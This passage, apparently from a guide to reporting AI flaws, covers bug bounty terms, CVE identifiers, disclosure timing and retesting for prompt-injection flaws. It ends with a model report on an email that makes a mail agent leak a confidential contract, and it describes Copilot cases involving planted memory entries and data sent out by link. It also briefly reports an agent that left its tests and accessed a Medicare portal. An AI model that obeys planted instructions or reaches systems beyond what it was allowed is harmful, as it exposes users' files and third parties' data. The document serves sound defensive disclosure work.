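| Main exclusions | Harmful content, leaks of the system prompt, kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations | Jailbreaks, and bypasses of content rules without a demonstrable effect on safety |

The supplier's advertising slogan would probably fail under both sets of rules. The contract leak has enough impact for either company, but at 2% it is far below OpenAI's threshold.

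That threshold has a practical justification. If an attack works half the time, engineers have a 97% chance of confirming it within five tries, and a team that receives many reports cannot run each one 149 times. But the threshold reflects how easily an attack can be confirmed, not how much risk it poses. In the earlier example of 10,000 mailboxes, the email that worked 2% of the time would be expected to cause 200 leaks. OpenAI's rule also doesn't define an attempt, so it is unclear whether a series of emails that eventually succeeds would count.

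Microsoft sets no minimum rate, but it requires a reliable proof of concept, which has a similar effect. The exclusion for flaws already under broad mitigation may matter more. A company could apply it to almost any prompt injection, since every developer of agents is working on defences against the whole class. The researcher can reduce that risk by reporting the specific path through which the contract leaked.

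In late 2024, Microsoft's bounty paid up to $30,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. By April 2026, the maximum in that category had fallen to $8,000, while code injection could earn $30,000. A leak might instead qualify as information disclosure, which paid up to $12,000.

### A flaw that several models share

When the same prompt-injection email succeeds against agents from three companies, it isn't obvious who should receive the report. The harness developer can argue that the model followed a stranger's instructions. The model developer can reply that it never promised perfect resistance, and that the harness allowed an unapproved message to be sent. Both arguments are reasonable, and both companies can do something about the leak.

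To help divide the repairs between the harness's developer and the model's developer, the assessor tests the email with the same model in another harness, then with another model in the original harness. If the leak disappears when the harness changes, the original harness's developer has the more immediate repair to make. If the same model leaks in both harnesses, the model's developer needs to know.

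Bounty rules can discourage researchers from reporting a flaw to the model's developer. Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Its general terms require researchers to keep a submission confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and a flaw in third-party software qualifies only if the researcher hasn't reported it to that software's vendor. If Microsoft treats another company's model as third-party software, a researcher who warns the model's developer first could lose the award. Microsoft argues that it coordinates disclosure itself and avoids paying twice for one flaw. This arrangement works less well when a weakness affects models from a dozen companies, most of which have no relationship with Microsoft.

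Longpre and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They propose a standard AI flaw report, so that researchers in different fields describe the system, the flaw and its effects in the same form. They also want developers to run broad disclosure programmes that legally protect good-faith research, and call for shared infrastructure that would send each report to everyone the flaw affects. They count as flaws both security vulnerabilities and safety problems that involve no attacker, such as the mailbox agent sending a contract without being asked.

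A shared form would not reduce the work of reproducing a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts, and a central store of unfixed attacks would be a valuable target for theft. The store's operators could share the general method and the affected products first, and release the text of the working attack only to developers who need it for testing. The organisers of the public attack competition already did part of this when they gave each company the attacks that had worked on its own models.

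### When a finding deserves a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for a particular flaw, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. It lets customers, journalists and security tools refer to the same flaw.

Prompt-injection vulnerabilities can receive CVE identifiers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws that the security company Varonis found in Copilot. Clicking a prepared link made Copilot run an attacker's instructions, which could send out private data. Asking Copilot to summarise a hostile web page could plant instructions in its permanent memory. Microsoft assigned the chain CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8, and fixed it on its own servers.

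Critics of such identifiers point out that customers had nothing to install. They also worry that the practice would have no obvious limit. A model's tendency to follow planted text has no clear boundaries, and giving every successful wording its own number would fill the catalogue with near-duplicates. Microsoft sets one limit by requiring a specific security impact beyond the injection itself.

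Customers still need to know what happened before the fix. With a public identifier, a company that used Copilot in the affected months can learn about the flaw and decide whether to search its logs or check the assistant's memory. Otherwise, developers could repair serious leaks on their servers and leave no public record.

There is a good case for giving a finding an identifier if it specifies a product, a boundary that failed and a change that would fix it. The contract leak meets that test because the harness let the agent send a private file to an address the user never approved. A report that a model follows instructions in hostile emails 2% of the time belongs in the model's published test results, but does not meet the test on its own.

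### How long to wait without a full fix

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day deadline common practice. Developers of AI products can take longer. BeyondMachines reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt, another Copilot flaw, on 31 August 2025, and that Microsoft patched it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026.

Nobody expects prompt injection in general to be completely fixed soon. Developers can argue for a long wait before publication, since any attacker can copy a published attack email and users can't patch a model. A researcher can answer that attackers may find the same wording themselves, since the attacks are written in ordinary language, and that users who know the risk can immediately turn off the agent's permission to send mail. An unlimited wait would also give the developer little reason to hurry.

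Microsoft's terms favour the developer. Researchers may describe a flaw in general terms only after it is fixed, and for another 30 days they must hold back details that would make attacks easier. Anyone who imposes a deadline loses the bounty. Read literally, these terms could keep a flaw secret for as long as Microsoft doesn't consider it fixed. Researchers should therefore decide before submitting whether they care more about publication than payment.

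Publishing in two steps addresses much of the concern on both sides. On the agreed date, the researcher describes the entry point, the harm and the settings that reduce it, even if the model is still vulnerable. The researcher keeps the exact wording private until the developer has a defence that withstands new versions of the attack. The description gives users something to act on, though a skilled attacker may be able to rebuild the email from it.

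### Whether blocking one email counts as a fix

Engineers can quickly add a filter that blocks the reported text, without the side effects of retraining a model. If the supplier has already sent the email to thousands of customers, the filter may prevent some leaks that same day.

A fix that stops only the reported email leaves the vulnerability in place, because the supplier can rewrite the sentence in a minute. The report should therefore stay open. Varonis's two Copilot findings, Reprompt and CoSnitch, show how similar separate attacks can be, as both began with a link that passed instructions to the assistant. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so the findings don't show that a narrow fix failed.

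Retesting should start with the original email. Ruling out the old 2% leak rate with 95% confidence takes 149 runs without a leak, so 50 clean runs are not enough. The assessor then tries reworded emails, text in attachments and images, and other ways to get the contract out of the mailbox, such as putting part of it in a web address. Someone who can adapt the attack to the fix should write some of these tests.

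A change to the harness is easier to check than a change to the model, because the result doesn't depend on what the model chooses to do. If the harness is now meant to block messages to addresses the user hasn't approved, the assessor can directly order the agent to send one and see whether the harness blocks it. A few attempts per route may be enough. The assessor should also confirm that the agent can still write its summaries and reply to approved suppliers.

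Some harm can remain after a good fix. If a hostile page planted a false entry in an assistant's memory last month, blocking the page today won't remove the entry. The developer has to find and delete any such entries, or tell users how to do it.

### Telling the owners of systems the agent touched

A report to the developer doesn't inform everyone a test may have harmed. If an agent leaves its test environment and reaches someone else's system, the owner of that system needs to know.

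In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and between ten and 40 days after OpenAI knew. By comparison, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluations in July and notified the organisations its models had reached four days later.

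A developer can have reasons to wait before notifying a system's owner. Agents produce enormous logs, and on a first reading the developer may mistake a harmless page request for an intrusion. An early notice with the wrong dates or accounts could misdirect the owner's security team.

The owner has the stronger claim, though, because it has server logs that the developer can't see, and it may delete them on a schedule. It also knows what the affected accounts can access, and it may have legal duties to the people whose data it holds. The developer can send a short first notice with the times, network addresses and accounts involved, mark what is uncertain, and correct the notice later.

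The same applies to independent researchers, who also carry a legal risk. Microsoft promises not to pursue good-faith research under its rules, but says it cannot bind a third party. Microsoft may share a report's content without identifying the researcher, but only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's written promise not to take legal action. This protects the researcher but could delay a warning to a company whose data is exposed. A researcher who has reached a third party's system should stop, keep the logs, and ask the developer and a lawyer that day how to notify the owner.

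### A model report on the mailbox flaw

The details below are invented, but they follow the mailbox test. The hostile email itself would go to the developer as a protected attachment.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Finding | Text in an outside email can make the agent send a confidential file to an address chosen by the attacker |
| System | Mail Agent 3.1, model build of 1 October 2026, extended thinking on; tested 5–6 October |
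| Settings and permissions | Reads all mail, opens the file store, sends messages without approval; optional injection classifier off |
| Threat model | A supplier who can send email, but cannot sign in as the user or change the model or harness |
| Steps | Restore the attached virtual machine; deliver the email; ask for a summary of the supplier emails; search outgoing traffic for the contract's unique phrase |
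| Expected result | A summary, and no outgoing message |
| Observed result | With the planted sentence, 1 leak in 50 runs (2%; 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 10.6%); without it, none in 50. In three more runs the agent opened the contract but sent nothing |
| Evidence of cause | The contract went to an address that appears only in the planted sentence |
| Observed harm | One invented contract reached the assessor's own server |
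| Inferred harm | Customers with the same permissions could lose real contracts; other files and leaks through web addresses not tested |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:L/SA:N. Attack requirements present because the email may need many tries; interaction passive because the user only asks for a summary; high impact on the file store, a separate system |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 6.9 with high attack complexity; 8.2 if the developer considers repeated emails no obstacle |
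| Logs | Screenshots, actions, written reasoning and network traffic for all 100 runs |
| Suggested fixes | In the harness, hold messages to new addresses until the user approves them, and block outside web addresses during summaries; in the model, train against this kind of email |
| Retest | 149 runs of the original email, then reworded emails, attachments and web addresses |
| Third parties | None reached; the test ran in a closed replica |
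| Publication | General description on a date agreed with the developer; exact wording withheld until the retest |
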